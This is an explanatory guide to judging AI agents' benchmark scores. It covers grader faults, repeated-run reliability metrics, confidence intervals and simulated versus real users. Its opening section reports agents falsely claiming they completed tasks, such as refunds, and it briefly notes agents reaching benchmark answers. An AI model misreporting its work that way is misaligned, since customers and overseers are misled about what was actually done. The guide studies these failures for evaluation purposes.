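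**Silent failures.** An agent can also fail without triggering an error message, for instance by telling a customer it issued a refund when it didn't. Advani examined 1,730 failed runs on τ²-Bench and found that agents falsely claimed success in 45% of the failures on airline tasks and 47% on retail tasks. The rate was only 3% on telecom tasks, where the simulated user can check the result, although other differences between the tasks may also have contributed. Across the eight models, the rate ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

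The benchmark's database check had already marked these runs as failures, but a score based on the agent's own report would have counted them as passes. In a real workflow, a customer might not discover the problem for weeks.

Agents often make the same mistake each time they attempt a task. Mehta found that when coding agents submitted five wrong fixes for a bug, the five were much more alike than fixes for unrelated bugs. In another experiment, Mehta repaired the bug before the agents started, and they still edited the correct code in 60% to 90% of runs, depending on the model.

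Advani also trained a simple text classifier to find false claims. It caught 72% of the false claims by flagging a tenth of the runs, compared with 13% for the best model judge. But half of the runs it flagged were false alarms, and it did worse on kinds of work it hadn't been trained on. Checking the database for the refund is more reliable.

### Faults that make scores too low

An empty reply could often pass the airline tasks in τ-bench, but agents also failed some of them without doing anything wrong. Kirgis and colleagues found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. Nine had expected answers that conflicted with the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. Without the faulty tasks, the average share of tasks passed on all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0% across 13 models.

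The true figure may be lower than 40%, because the researchers looked for faults in failed runs and didn't check the successful ones for undeserved passes. Deciding which tasks are faulty takes judgement. Researchers at Amazon had reviewed the same 50 tasks and flagged 24 as faulty, but the two teams agreed on only 41 of the 50. GPT-5 caught 23 of the 25 tasks that Kirgis and colleagues considered faulty, but also flagged 12 that they considered sound.

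Dong and colleagues reviewed 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures and found that 23 of the verdicts (15.3%) were wrong. Allowing for chance, the true share is probably between 10% and 22%. In 16 of the 23, the agent had done the task and the grader rejected its work. In the other seven, the task was impossible, such as reporting the battery level of a simulated computer that had no battery.

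The rate of wrong verdicts varied a lot between benchmarks. WebArena's graders wrongly failed 5 of 23 runs, but the reviewers found no wrong verdicts in 24 runs on WorkArena, which checks records in the business software ServiceNow. WorkArena is closer to the marketplace's work than the other benchmarks, so its result is mildly reassuring about tests that check business records.

Tests that use live websites can also break when the sites change. Zhu and colleagues found that this had happened to 13 of 46 web-browser tasks in OSWorld, a test of computer use. The broken tasks made one agent's score on the 46 tasks 28 points too low.

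### Which runs to read, and what to do about the score

With a score of 97%, correcting undeserved failures can raise the score by at most three points, while correcting undeserved passes could lower it much further. The marketplace should therefore spend most of its time checking the passes. For an agent that scored 30%, checking the failures would matter more.

1. **Test the grader on work of known quality.** Give it a correct solution, a wrong one, an empty reply, and the most common decision repeated for every task. Do this on the machines that will run the test. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, reran the official solutions to 140 tasks in one coding benchmark on four types of machine, and only 11 met the benchmark's own standard every time.
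2. **Read the failures.** Read all of them if there are fewer than about 50, or a random 50 otherwise. Record whether each was the agent's mistake, the grader's mistake, an impossible task or a run that hit a limit.
3. **Read at least 60 random passes.** If all 60 are sound, fewer than 5% of the passes are probably undeserved. Also read passes that look suspicious, such as very short runs or ones that skipped a required tool, but leave these extra runs out of the estimate because they aren't a random sample.
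4. **Have two people judge each run separately.** Neither should know what the other decided. A model can suggest runs to look at, but a person should confirm each fault.
5. **Correct the score or discard it.** If the faults are limited to particular tasks, remove or repair those tasks and score the rest again. If they are scattered, estimate their effect from the random samples. Discard the score if the agent had access to the answers, if a trivial agent does nearly as well, or if the logs are missing.

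For scattered faults, let *p* be the reported success rate, *f* the share of passes that were undeserved and *g* the share of failures that were undeserved. Then:

corrected success rate = *p* × (1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*) × *g*

Zhu and colleagues use a simpler version for errors in the answer key, in which *f* and *g* are equal.

Suppose the marketplace's staff read all six failures and find that the agent was right in two of them. They also read 60 randomly chosen passes. In five, the agent cleared the account without checking its links to suspected accounts, so it was right only by luck. The corrected rate is 0.97 × (1 − 5/60) + 0.03 × 2/6, or about 90%. Because 60 is a small sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 80% to 95%.

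If a rival agent had scored 93% on the same test, the marketplace could no longer assume its own choice was better. It would have to read the rival's runs the same way, since the rival may have skipped the check more often or never skipped it.

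## Measure how steadily the agent succeeds

The marketplace's agent attempted each of the 200 test tasks once. Even with perfect grading, its average score wouldn't show whether the agent would reach the same decision on the same account tomorrow, or whether a reworded report or a failed tool call would change that decision. The score also wouldn't show whether the agent can tell when it is likely to be wrong, or how bad its mistakes are.

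*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) argues that a claim about reliability needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence from those conditions. A figure such as "97%" provides none of these on its own. The paper also recommends reporting how often an agent succeeds on every one of several attempts.

### Two agents with the same score

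The usual measure for this is pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on the same task in all of *k* separate runs. If *p*ₜ is the agent's chance of passing task *t* on any one run, and there are *T* tasks, then:

pass^k = (*p*₁ᵏ + *p*₂ᵏ + … + *p*_Tᵏ) ÷ *T*

The simplest way to measure pass^8 is to run every task eight times and calculate the share of tasks that pass all eight times. This differs from pass@8, the chance that at least one of eight runs succeeds. As the number of runs, k, increases, pass@k rises and pass^k falls.

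Suppose two agents both score 97%. One fails at random, with a 3% chance of failing on each run of every task. The other always fails the same 3% of tasks and passes the rest.

| | Random errors | Same 3% every time |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on one run | 97% | 97% |
| pass^8 | 0.97⁸ = 78% | 97% |
| Tasks out of 200 with mixed results over eight runs | about 43 | 0 |
| Wrong decisions on 20,000 accounts | about 600 | about 600 |

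Fixed errors are usually easier to manage if staff can recognise the cases that cause them. If the agent always fails on accounts that share an address, the marketplace can send those accounts to staff and let the agent handle the rest. It can't do this with random errors because it can't predict which cases will fail. Two users with identical records may get different decisions, and anyone who reruns a failed case to diagnose it will usually see it pass.

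If the agent's errors are random and independent, the marketplace could cut the error rate from 3% to about 0.3% by running the agent three times on each account and taking the majority decision. An agent with fixed errors would give the same wrong answer all three times. It would also misjudge the same users every month, and any appeal sent back to it would fail.

Real agents mix the two patterns. For most bugs in Mehta's tests, a coding agent either succeeded in all five attempts or failed in all five. But GPT-5's totals imply that it had mixed results on at least 11 of the 50 bugs. The marketplace can't tell from one run which pattern its agent follows. Rerunning all 200 tasks even once would help, because an agent with fixed errors would fail the same six tasks again, while one with random errors would mostly fail different ones.

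### What to measure besides the average

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides reliability into four dimensions taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. **Consistency** is whether repeated runs turn out the same. **Robustness** is whether performance holds up when the wording, data formats or tools vary. **Predictability** is whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results. **Safety**, in the paper's narrow sense, is how often and how seriously the agent breaks rules. The framework deals with ordinary variation and accidental faults, so deliberate attacks need separate tests.

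Twelve metrics measure the four dimensions, each on a scale from 0 to 1 where higher is better. Outcome consistency compares repeated runs of the same task. If *p*ₜ is now the observed share of runs on task *t* that succeed, then:

outcome consistency = the average of (2*p*ₜ − 1)² over all tasks = (1 ÷ *T*) × Σₜ (2*p*ₜ − 1)²

With five runs, a task scores 1 if all five have the same outcome, 0.36 if they split four to one, and 0.04 if they split three to two. An agent that fails every task every time also scores 1, so this metric is only useful alongside accuracy.

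Prompt robustness is the share of the agent's accuracy that survives when someone rewords the instructions:

prompt robustness = accuracy with reworded instructions ÷ accuracy with the original ones, up to a maximum of 1

*R*_prompt = min(Acc_reworded ÷ Acc_original, 1)

An agent that drops from 80% to 60% when the wording changes therefore scores 0.75.

Calibration is how closely the agent's stated confidence matches its actual success rate. To calculate it, a tester groups the tasks into bands by confidence. Princeton's *Methodology* page, which documents the metrics, specifies ten bands. In each band *b*, the tester takes the gap between the success rate *y*_b and the average confidence *c*_b. The tester then averages the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more tasks, and subtracts the result from 1:

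calibration = 1 − Σ_b (*n*_b ÷ *N*) × |*y*_b − *c*_b|

Here *n*_b is the number of tasks in the band and *N* is the total number.

A well-calibrated agent's errors can still be hard to find. Suppose the marketplace's agent reported 99% confidence on all 200 tasks. Its calibration would be an excellent 0.98, but its confidence couldn't be used to identify the six wrong decisions. A separate metric, discrimination, is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. This agent would score 0.5, the same as guessing. Discrimination matters more than calibration when a company wants to send doubtful cases to people, as in the clinical audits where Sonnet 5 needed less human review than GPT-5.4.

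### How 15 models scored

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require steps such as browsing the web and reading files, and each has one short answer. The team used only the 26 airline tasks in τ-bench that researchers at Amazon hadn't flagged as faulty.

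Each agent attempted every task five times. The team set the temperature, which controls randomness in word choice, to zero where the model allowed it. Results still varied, partly because servers don't perform the calculations exactly the same way each time. The team also tried five rewordings of each task, changed data formats, and made some tool calls fail. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was and used GPT-4o to assess whether the agent had broken any rules.

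The table gives the lowest and highest scores in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, averaged over the two benchmarks.

| Dimension | Metric | What it compares or measures | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Success or failure across runs | 0.55–0.87 |
| | Mix of actions | Which kinds of action the agent takes | 0.77–0.90 |
| | Order of actions | The sequence in which it takes them | 0.58–0.78 |
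| | Resources | Cost, time and number of calls | 0.68–0.81 |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail | 0.81–1.00 |
| | Environment | Accuracy when data formats change | 0.82–1.00 |
| | Prompt | Accuracy when the wording changes | 0.76–0.96 |
| Predictability | Calibration | Confidence against success rate | 0.36–0.93 |
| | Discrimination | Confidence in successes against failures | 0.54–0.75 |
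| | Brier score | Confidence against each result | 0.43–0.84 |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks with no broken rule | 0.67–0.99 |
| | Harm severity | How mild the violations are | 0.39–0.88 |

**Consistency** was weak even among recent models. GPT-5.5 scored 0.60 for outcome consistency on Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA. With five runs per task, that score means it passed some runs and failed others on at least 40% of the questions. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.84, which means mixed results on roughly 17% to 25%. Agents also tended to use the same kinds of action each time but in a different order, which would make it harder for an auditor to check whether they had followed a procedure.

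**Robustness** to tool faults was close to 1 for most agents, but the test showed them few errors. The team's program gave each call a 20% chance of a fault, then retried the call up to three times itself, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery, so only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) would have returned an error to the agent. *ReliabilityBench* (2026), which simulates scheduling, travel booking, customer support and online shopping, found that performance fell more steeply in the fault tests than in the robustness tests, and that single-run scores overstated reliability by 20% to 40%. A company whose tools often time out should test the agent with the kinds of faults those tools produce.

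In Rabanser and colleagues' study, rewording caused agents more trouble than faults did. The rewordings kept the meaning but imitated hurried typing, with abbreviations, typos and unfinished sentences. After rewording, Gemini 2.5 Flash kept 69% of its accuracy on GAIA, while Gemini 3.5 Flash kept 88%. The marketplace's agent will read explanations and complaints that users write in many styles, so it should pass a similar test.

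**Predictability** improved in calibration, which is generally better in newer models, but not consistently in discrimination, which is how well an agent's confidence separates its successes from its failures. On τ-bench, all the agents were overconfident, and most discriminated no better than chance. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. Discrimination was higher on GAIA, but it fell from 0.77 with Gemini 2.5 Flash to 0.57 with Gemini 3.5 Flash.

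Faulty answer keys can also make an agent look overconfident, because the grader may reject a correct answer that the agent was sure of. Gemini 2.5 Pro's calibration was 0.56 on the full set of airline tasks and 0.77 on the 26 sound ones.

Safety improved a great deal. Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024, broke at least one rule on 64% of the τ-bench tasks, compared with 3% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. GPT-4o judged the violations, so these figures have the usual weaknesses of a model judge.

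### Does reliability lag behind accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid progress in accuracy produced only small improvements in reliability. This partly depends on how they calculate the overall score:

overall reliability = (consistency + predictability + robustness) ÷ 3

The consistency score gives equal weight to outcomes, actions and resources. Robustness is the average of its three metrics, and predictability is the Brier score alone. Safety is left out because an average could hide a rare but catastrophic failure.

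On this measure, the most reliable agent scored 0.87 and Claude 3 Haiku, the oldest, scored 0.69. Their accuracy was 74.6% and 16.7%, respectively. The reliability gap is only 0.18, compared with 57.9 percentage points for accuracy, partly because a score of 0.69 can rise by at most 0.31. The most reliable agent closed 70% of Claude 3 Haiku's gap to perfect accuracy and 58% of its gap to perfect reliability, so reliability still lags, but by much less than the raw scores suggest.

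Claude 3 Haiku's overall reliability starts so high because the score credits a weak agent for failing consistently. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* page shows an overall reliability of 0.70 on τ-bench, even though the model succeeded only 20.5% of the time. Its robustness was 0.98, since an agent that rarely succeeds has little accuracy to lose.

The Brier score has the opposite effect, because it rises with accuracy. For each task, a tester squares the difference between the agent's confidence and the result, counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0. The tester then averages the squares and subtracts that average from 1. An agent that always reports 100% confidence gets a Brier score equal to its accuracy, even though its confidence is useless for finding errors. The following correlations, calculated from the tracker's rounded scores for the 15 agents, show how much this matters. A correlation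 of 1 means the two scores rise together in a straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

| Score | Range | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Overall reliability | 0.69–0.87 | 0.92 |
| Predictability (Brier score) | 0.43–0.84 | 0.93 |
| Consistency | 0.69–0.84 | 0.54 |
| Robustness | 0.84–0.99 | 0.31 |
| Average of consistency and robustness | 0.78–0.90 | 0.55 |

With the standard weighting, more accurate agents nearly always score higher on reliability. When predictability is excluded from the score, the relationship is much looser, and one agent with 27.9% accuracy ties with GPT-5.5, which has 71.1%. The evidence for a lag is therefore strongest for consistency and for discrimination, which has no separate weight in the overall score.

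Below 100% accuracy, equally accurate agents can differ in how consistent they are. Two agents in the tracker were right about 50% of the time, but their outcome consistency was 0.55 and 0.67. Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent with 100% accuracy would also be perfectly consistent, but point out that current agents are far from that.

The newest models in the study are not all more reliable than earlier ones. On Princeton's *Provider* page for Google, outcome consistency on GAIA rises from 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.83 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced. Consistency also varies with the type of task. On Princeton's *Agent* page, GPT-5.5 has an overall consistency of 0.61 on GAIA and 0.84 on τ-bench. The study has no results for later models such as Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Sol, so a buyer considering one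 of those would need new tests.

Buyers should also avoid figures from the study's first version. Its formula gave a task zero for outcome consistency unless all the runs agreed, so a task passed in four of five runs scored the same as one passed in three. The team has since corrected the formula and blocked three ways agents could access GAIA's answers.

The marketplace should look mainly at outcome consistency, because users with the same record should get the same decision, and at discrimination, because that determines whether staff can concentrate on the doubtful cases. It doesn't need an overall score. The order of actions matters if someone has to audit the reviews. The scores it should require depend on how much the agent does alone. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks might be a useful assistant, since a person checks its work, but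 unacceptable without that check.

### How precise the 97% is

Even a perfectly steady agent's score depends partly on which tasks are in the test, and a confidence interval shows roughly how much. For a success rate *p* on *n* tasks, Wilson's formula, which works well for scores near 100%, gives:

95% interval = [*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

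If an agent passes 194 of 200 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 93.6% to 98.6%. If someone repeatedly drew 200 tasks from the same source and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the agent's true success rate.

Small tests give much wider intervals. For 21 passes in 26 tasks, or 81%, the interval is about 62% to 91%. Small differences between agents on Rabanser and colleagues' 26 airline tasks are therefore weak evidence that one agent is better.

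The interval accounts only for chance in the selection of tasks and in the agent's performance on them, not for grading errors, which can matter more. After reading the logs, the marketplace estimated its agent's success rate at about 90%, below the bottom of the interval.

The formula also assumes that the 200 tasks are independent. If the builders made them from 20 templates, and the agent usually passes or fails all the tasks from a template together, the sample is closer to 20 cases than to 200. Repeated runs don't solve this problem, because running the 200 tasks five times produces 1,000 results but no new tasks. The marketplace should therefore average the five results for each task, then calculate an interval using the usual standard error of a mean. Wilson's formula doesn't apply to these averages.

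The interval would be the same for the agent with random errors and the one with fixed errors, since both passed 194 tasks. It also covers only tasks like those in the test, not tasks on the marketplace's real accounts.

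## See whether scores carry over to new tasks and real people

The marketplace's real accounts will differ from its 200 test tasks in many ways, so if the agent did worse on them, the marketplace would struggle to tell which difference was the cause. Researchers can separate the causes by changing one thing at a time. Some have given the same agents new tasks, and others have replaced a test's simulated users with real people.

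### A competition with hidden tasks

In the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench challenge, teams competed to build agents that help engineers look after industrial equipment, mainly the chillers that cool large buildings. A task might ask for a chiller's sensor readings, the faults a certain sensor can detect, or the repair jobs engineers could do together. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 ASSETOPSBENCH Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) reports that 149 teams registered, but only 11 earned scores on both tracks.

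Teams on the planning track improved the instructions for dividing a task into steps, and teams on the execution track improved the software that carried out those steps. The part that a team wasn't working on stayed the same, and every entry used the same language model, Llama-3-70B.

Each team could make up to 50 attempts. After each one, it saw what share of 11 public tasks its entry had passed, but not the tasks themselves. The organisers then ran each team's best entry on 11 hidden tasks.

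| | Planning | Execution |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | 20 | 13 |
| Average public score | 54.03% | 54.55% |
| Average hidden score | 42.73% | 53.15% |
| Change in points | −11.3 | −1.4 |
| Rank correlation, public and hidden | 0.69 | −0.13 |

On the planning track, teams that did well on the public tasks tended to do well on the hidden ones, but nearly every team scored lower on the hidden tasks. On the execution track, the average score was almost the same on both sets of tasks, but a team's public rank did not predict its hidden rank.

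Teams' rankings can change on new tasks even when the average score doesn't, because individual gains and losses cancel out. The leader on the public execution tasks fell from 73% to 45% on the hidden ones, while two other teams rose from 45% to 64%. The average stayed about the same, but the former leader now ranked below both of those teams.

Some of the drop in planning scores probably comes from how the organisers chose the entries, and the hidden planning tasks may also have been harder. If a team makes 30 attempts and keeps the highest score, part of that score is luck, which doesn't carry over to new tasks. Teams made more attempts at planning than at execution, so this effect would be larger for planning. A vendor that tries many versions of its agent on a benchmark and quotes the best result will overstate the agent's performance in the same way.

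### How much weight the competition can bear

Each entry passes or fails each of 11 tasks, so one task is worth 9 points. The 13 execution teams had only five different public scores. On the planning track, an entry with only cosmetic changes to the starter kit tied for the top public score with an entry whose prompt was almost 12 times as long. Eleven tasks are too few to tell whether the two entries were equally good.

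Chance alone could have produced the execution result. An agent that succeeds on 54% of all such tasks would typically score about 15 points above or below that on a random set of 11. In *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, a later paper with the same lead author, Patel and colleagues put the 95% confidence interval for the execution correlation at roughly −0.64 to 0.45. They call the result suggestive only. The original analysis concludes that public standing doesn't predict hidden performance, which is too strong, since the interval includes a moderate positive correlation. For planning, the interval is about 0.35 to 0.87, so there the order almost certainly carried over to some degree. (An appendix to the original analysis gives the planning correlation as 0.62, probably because it counts only the 11 teams with scores on both tracks.)

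Most of the hidden tasks in the full list were also variations on the public tasks with the same equipment, although the main text describes the hidden tasks as covering unseen types of equipment. For example, one public task is to identify which faults of Chiller 6 its supply-temperature sensor can detect, and the matching hidden task is to do the same for the chiller's temperature and power-input sensors.

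Changing the equipment can have a much larger effect. In PHMForge, the test of agents that diagnose industrial machinery, the success rate was 84% on bearings and 43% on motors, although the tasks had the same format. Testing an agent only on bearings would not have revealed the lower success rate on motors.

Every team used Llama-3-70B, so the competition compared prompts and harnesses. It can't show whether a ranking of language models would carry over, which is often what a buyer wants to know.

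### Ranking agents by predictive validity

The instability in the competition is one reason Patel and colleagues propose ranking agents by predictive validity instead of by average score. They suggest three ways to measure this correlation between agents' order on a benchmark and on other tasks:

1. **Held-out tasks.** Split the benchmark at random, keeping the same mix of task types in each part. Rank the agents on one part and check whether their order holds on the other.
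2. **A new category.** Rank the agents on every category except one, such as hydraulic pumps, and check whether their order holds on the missing category. Repeat this for each category.
3. **Altered tasks.** Reword the requests, rename the equipment, describe the dates differently or add irrelevant details, all without changing the right answers. Then check whether the order holds.

A correlation describes a whole list of agents, so it can't say which agent on the list is best. For that, Patel and colleagues suggest a separate score for each agent:

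PV = α × average score − β × variation in rank − γ × spread of scores

Variation in rank is how much an agent's position changes across the three tests. Spread is the range covered by the middle half of its scores on individual tasks. The weights α, β and γ set the penalty for inconsistency, so an agent with a slightly lower average could come first if its rank varied less. Patel and colleagues haven't chosen the weights yet, but they plan to use those that best predict agents' order on new categories and altered tasks.

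They have also said what would change their minds. They will publish their position as refuted if a controlled experiment fails to meet these conditions:

- The rank correlation is below 0.85 on at least two of the three tests.
- The top three agents drop out of the top five in at least 10% of random splits.
- Agents with higher averages tend to have less stable ranks, with a correlation above 0.2.
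- The top ten under the new score overlaps with the ordinary top ten by less than 0.85, where overlap is the number of agents on both lists divided by the number on either.

These conditions are usefully specific, but some are too easy to meet. If the two top-ten lists differ by a single agent, they share nine of 11 agents, an overlap of 0.82, which already meets the last condition. A correlation below 0.85 is also unsurprising when a test is small, because chance reorders similar agents even if the tasks haven't changed. It would be fairer to estimate the correlation expected if only chance changed the rankings, then check whether the observed one is lower.

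Patel and colleagues haven't run the experiment. They also acknowledge that all three tests stay within one benchmark, so a ranking could pass them and still predict factory results poorly.

### The case that scores do carry over

However, there is good evidence that scores do carry over to new tasks. An analysis called Exgentic, cited by Patel and colleagues, compared how agents ranked on six very different benchmarks and found rank correlations from 0.32 to 0.85. All of these are positive, so an agent that does well on one benchmark tends to do well on the others, although Patel and colleagues present the results as a sign of poor generalisation.

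In *PACE*, Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) predicted agents' scores without running any agents. They collected 14 models' results on four agent benchmarks and on nearly 60,000 items from 19 cheaper tests, such as logic puzzles, exam questions and short programming exercises. For each agent benchmark, they picked the 100 items on which the models' results best matched their order on that benchmark, favouring some items that also captured broad differences between models. They then fitted a formula that predicts a model's agent score from its results on those items.

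Song and colleagues tested the method by leaving out one model at a time. They used the other 13 models to choose the items and fit the formula, then predicted the missing model's score. They also trained a version that predicts which of two models will do better.

| Agent benchmark | What the agent does | Average error, in points | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
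| GAIA | Answers questions using the web and files | 5.8 | 0.79 | 83% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixes software bugs | 2.1 | 0.67 | 79% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | Fixes bugs reported with images | 2.2 | 0.89 | 85% |
| SWT-Bench | Writes tests that expose bugs | 5.1 | 0.89 | 90% |

The cheap items need no tools and take one step, yet they predicted success at long, multi-step tasks. Running the whole set costs less than 1% of what a full agent evaluation costs. Of the 100 items chosen to predict scores on SWE-bench Verified, which involves no images, 65 tested visual understanding. Those items presumably worked because stronger models tend to be better at most things, including visual puzzles and repairing software. If so, a buyer can reasonably expect a model with much higher scores on many benchmarks to do the buyer's work better too, even if none of the benchmarks resembles that work.

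Song and colleagues warn that their predictions may be worse for a new model that differs greatly from the 14 they used. If developers trained models on the chosen puzzles, scores would rise without any improvement at fixing bugs. Three of the four agent benchmarks involve software development, and none involves office procedures. Roig tested models on office data, using files, spreadsheets and databases. He found that newer Llama and Qwen models didn't always beat older ones, although they generally do on ordinary benchmarks. Most of those models were small by current standards.

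### Why both can be true

In PACE, Song and colleagues ran 14 models from several companies in one harness, so their results depend on differences between models. The competition used one model with many prompts and harnesses, so its entries probably differed less from one another.

Small differences are harder to reproduce. A standard formula from educational testing shows why. Suppose several agents take two tests with the same number of tasks, drawn from the same source. The correlation to expect between their scores is roughly:

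expected correlation = *V* ÷ (*V* + *E*)

*V* is the variance of the agents' true success rates, which is the square of their typical distance from the average. *E* is the variance that chance adds to each score. If the agents' average success rate is *p* percent on *n* tasks, *E* is about *p* × (100 − *p*) ÷ *n*.

In the competition, *E* was about 54 × 46 ÷ 11, or 226. If the teams' true success rates were typically 5 points from the average, *V* would be 25 and the expected correlation only 0.10. At 20 points, the expected correlation would be 0.64. The actual results fit this pattern. The order of the 11 fully ranked teams carried over for planning, where combined public and hidden scores ranged from 33 to 60, but not for execution, where they ranged only from 41 to 57.

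PACE shows a similar pattern. Its predictions for SWE-bench Verified had the smallest average error but the lowest rank correlation. That would happen if the 14 models' scores were close together, because predictions near the average would never be far wrong but would often put two models in the wrong order.

The marketplace can use the formula to decide how far to trust its own comparisons. Suppose it gives every agent on its shortlist 200 tasks, then gives them 200 new tasks from the same source:

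| Agents on the shortlist | Average success rate | Typical distance from the average | Expected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mixture of strong and weak agents | 80% | 10 points | 0.93 |
| Leading agents of similar quality | 95% | 1 point | 0.30 |

A score on 200 tasks is therefore useful for eliminating weak agents but not for choosing among the best. With 2,000 tasks, the expected correlation for the similar agents would rise to about 0.81, but the winner would still be only about a point better than average. When the difference is that small, an agent's cost or how easy its mistakes are to find may matter more.

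These figures assume that the new tasks come from the same source. When the type of work changes, the models' ranking can change for reasons other than chance. In CRM-Agent-Bench, for example, one model ranked twelfth overall but first in customer support.

### Replacing simulated users with people

Many tests of customer-service agents use a language model to play the customer. These simulated users are cheap and easy to run thousands of times, but they may not behave like real customers. Two research teams checked this by having people play the customers in τ-bench while keeping the agent, tasks and automatic grader the same.

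Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 adults in the United States for *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. Three people attempted each of 165 airline and retail tasks with an agent using GPT-5.2, and the agent succeeded 63.6% of the time. The researchers also tested the agent with 31 simulated users. Its success rate was higher with most of those that used general-purpose models, as high as 77.8%.

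Four simulated users ran on models trained specifically to imitate people or play roles. The agent scored lower with these than with real people, but a lower score doesn't mean a simulated user is more realistic. Zhou and colleagues think the agent did worse because these models were bad at following their instructions.

One retail task, in which a customer wants to return an air purifier, shows how the conversations differed. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, a participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences and explained that it didn't remember the order number. It finished in three turns, while the participant took eight. Across all tasks, 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, and people were polite in 15% of theirs.

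Zhou and colleagues grouped the tasks by difficulty and measured the difference between the agent's success rate with each simulated user and its rate with people. The average gap was 9.6 points when GPT-4o simulated the user and 17.2 when the newer GPT-5.1 did. Different groups of people also differed by an average of 8.1 points, so by this measure GPT-4o was only slightly worse than another group of participants would have been. GPT-4o matched people much less closely in how it wrote.

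Participants often disagreed with the grader too. They reported success in 71% of the conversations that the grader failed, and failure or only partial success in about a third of those it passed. Some of these disagreements may come from faults in τ-bench, whose grader can reject a valid solution. But customers can't see the database, so they may also believe an agent that wrongly says it has changed their booking. A buyer should therefore measure customer satisfaction and correct outcomes separately.

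### Differences between groups of people

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited nine groups of people, most with about 40 members. The groups differed by country and, within the United States, by age and dialect. Each person attempted four of 18 retail tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent.

To choose the tasks, the researchers ran every retail task five times with GPT-4o playing both the agent and the simulated user, then picked three tasks at each level of success, from zero successful runs to five. This selection set the average success rate with simulated users at 50%. With US participants, the average was 45.2%, which looks close.

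Results with simulated and real users matched much less closely at particular levels of difficulty. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of US participants on tasks where it had never succeeded with the simulated user, and with only 39.0% on tasks where it had succeeded with the simulated user 60% of the time. The gap averaged 15.1 points across all six levels, but gaps in opposite directions mostly cancelled out in the overall average.

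Part of the gap on the hardest tasks may come from how the tasks were selected. An agent that succeeds at a task 20% of the time has about a one in three chance (0.8⁵) of failing it five times in a row, so the agent would probably have done better on some of the "0%" tasks in a new set of simulated runs too. Luck in the selection less easily explains the 21-point drop on the middling tasks, although there were only three of them.

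The agent succeeded with 50.6% of White participants who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% of Black participants who spoke African American Vernacular English. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was largest among people aged 55 and over (52.1% against 33.4%), although only 22 of the Black participants were in that age group. Differences between young adults in India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States were smaller and could be due to chance.

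The agent took the right action with the wrong details, such as returning the wrong item, in 39% of conversations with speakers of African American Vernacular English, compared with 25% for speakers of Standard American English. A test with one standard simulated user would miss this difference. If the marketplace's agent asks users to explain suspicious activity, it could misjudge innocent people more often in some groups than in others, even if its average accuracy is good.

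### Where the studies agree and differ

| | Zhou and colleagues | Seshadri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People | 451 in the United States | About 340 in four countries |
| Tasks | 165, airline and retail | 18, retail only |
| Agent | GPT-5.2 | GPT-4o |
| Success with people | 63.6% | 45.2% (US participants) |
| Success with simulated users | Up to 77.8% | 50% on the same tasks |

The two success rates with people aren't comparable because the agents and tasks were different. Both teams found that simulated users are too polite and that the agent's score depends on which model plays the customer. In Seshadri and colleagues' tests on all 115 retail tasks, the same agent scored 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5.

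The two teams disagree about whether simulated users always make tasks easier. Zhou and colleagues describe them as an "easy mode" for agents, but Seshadri and colleagues found that agents did worse on the hardest tasks with simulated users than with people. Both teams tried to make simulated users more realistic, with different results. Seshadri and colleagues reduced the gap for some groups by telling the simulated user to be less polite. Zhou and colleagues tried a longer set of instructions on 50 tasks, asking the simulated user to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and show frustration. Its politeness became more realistic, but the gap in success rates grew from 18 to 29 points.

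Zhou and colleagues suggest that simulated users make tasks easier partly by giving too much information at the start. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) tested this indirectly by keeping GPT-5.5 as the agent on 375 tasks from the τ-bench family and changing only the model that played the customer. Across seven customer models, the agent's average success rate ranged from 64.4% to 79.6%. The simulated users most often broke their instructions by giving information too early, but this changed the agent's success rate by only about 4 points on average, and in many cases raised it. It also saved the agent about one tool call per successful task. When the simulated user abandoned its goal, success fell by 52 points, so a low score may be the simulated user's fault rather than the agent's.

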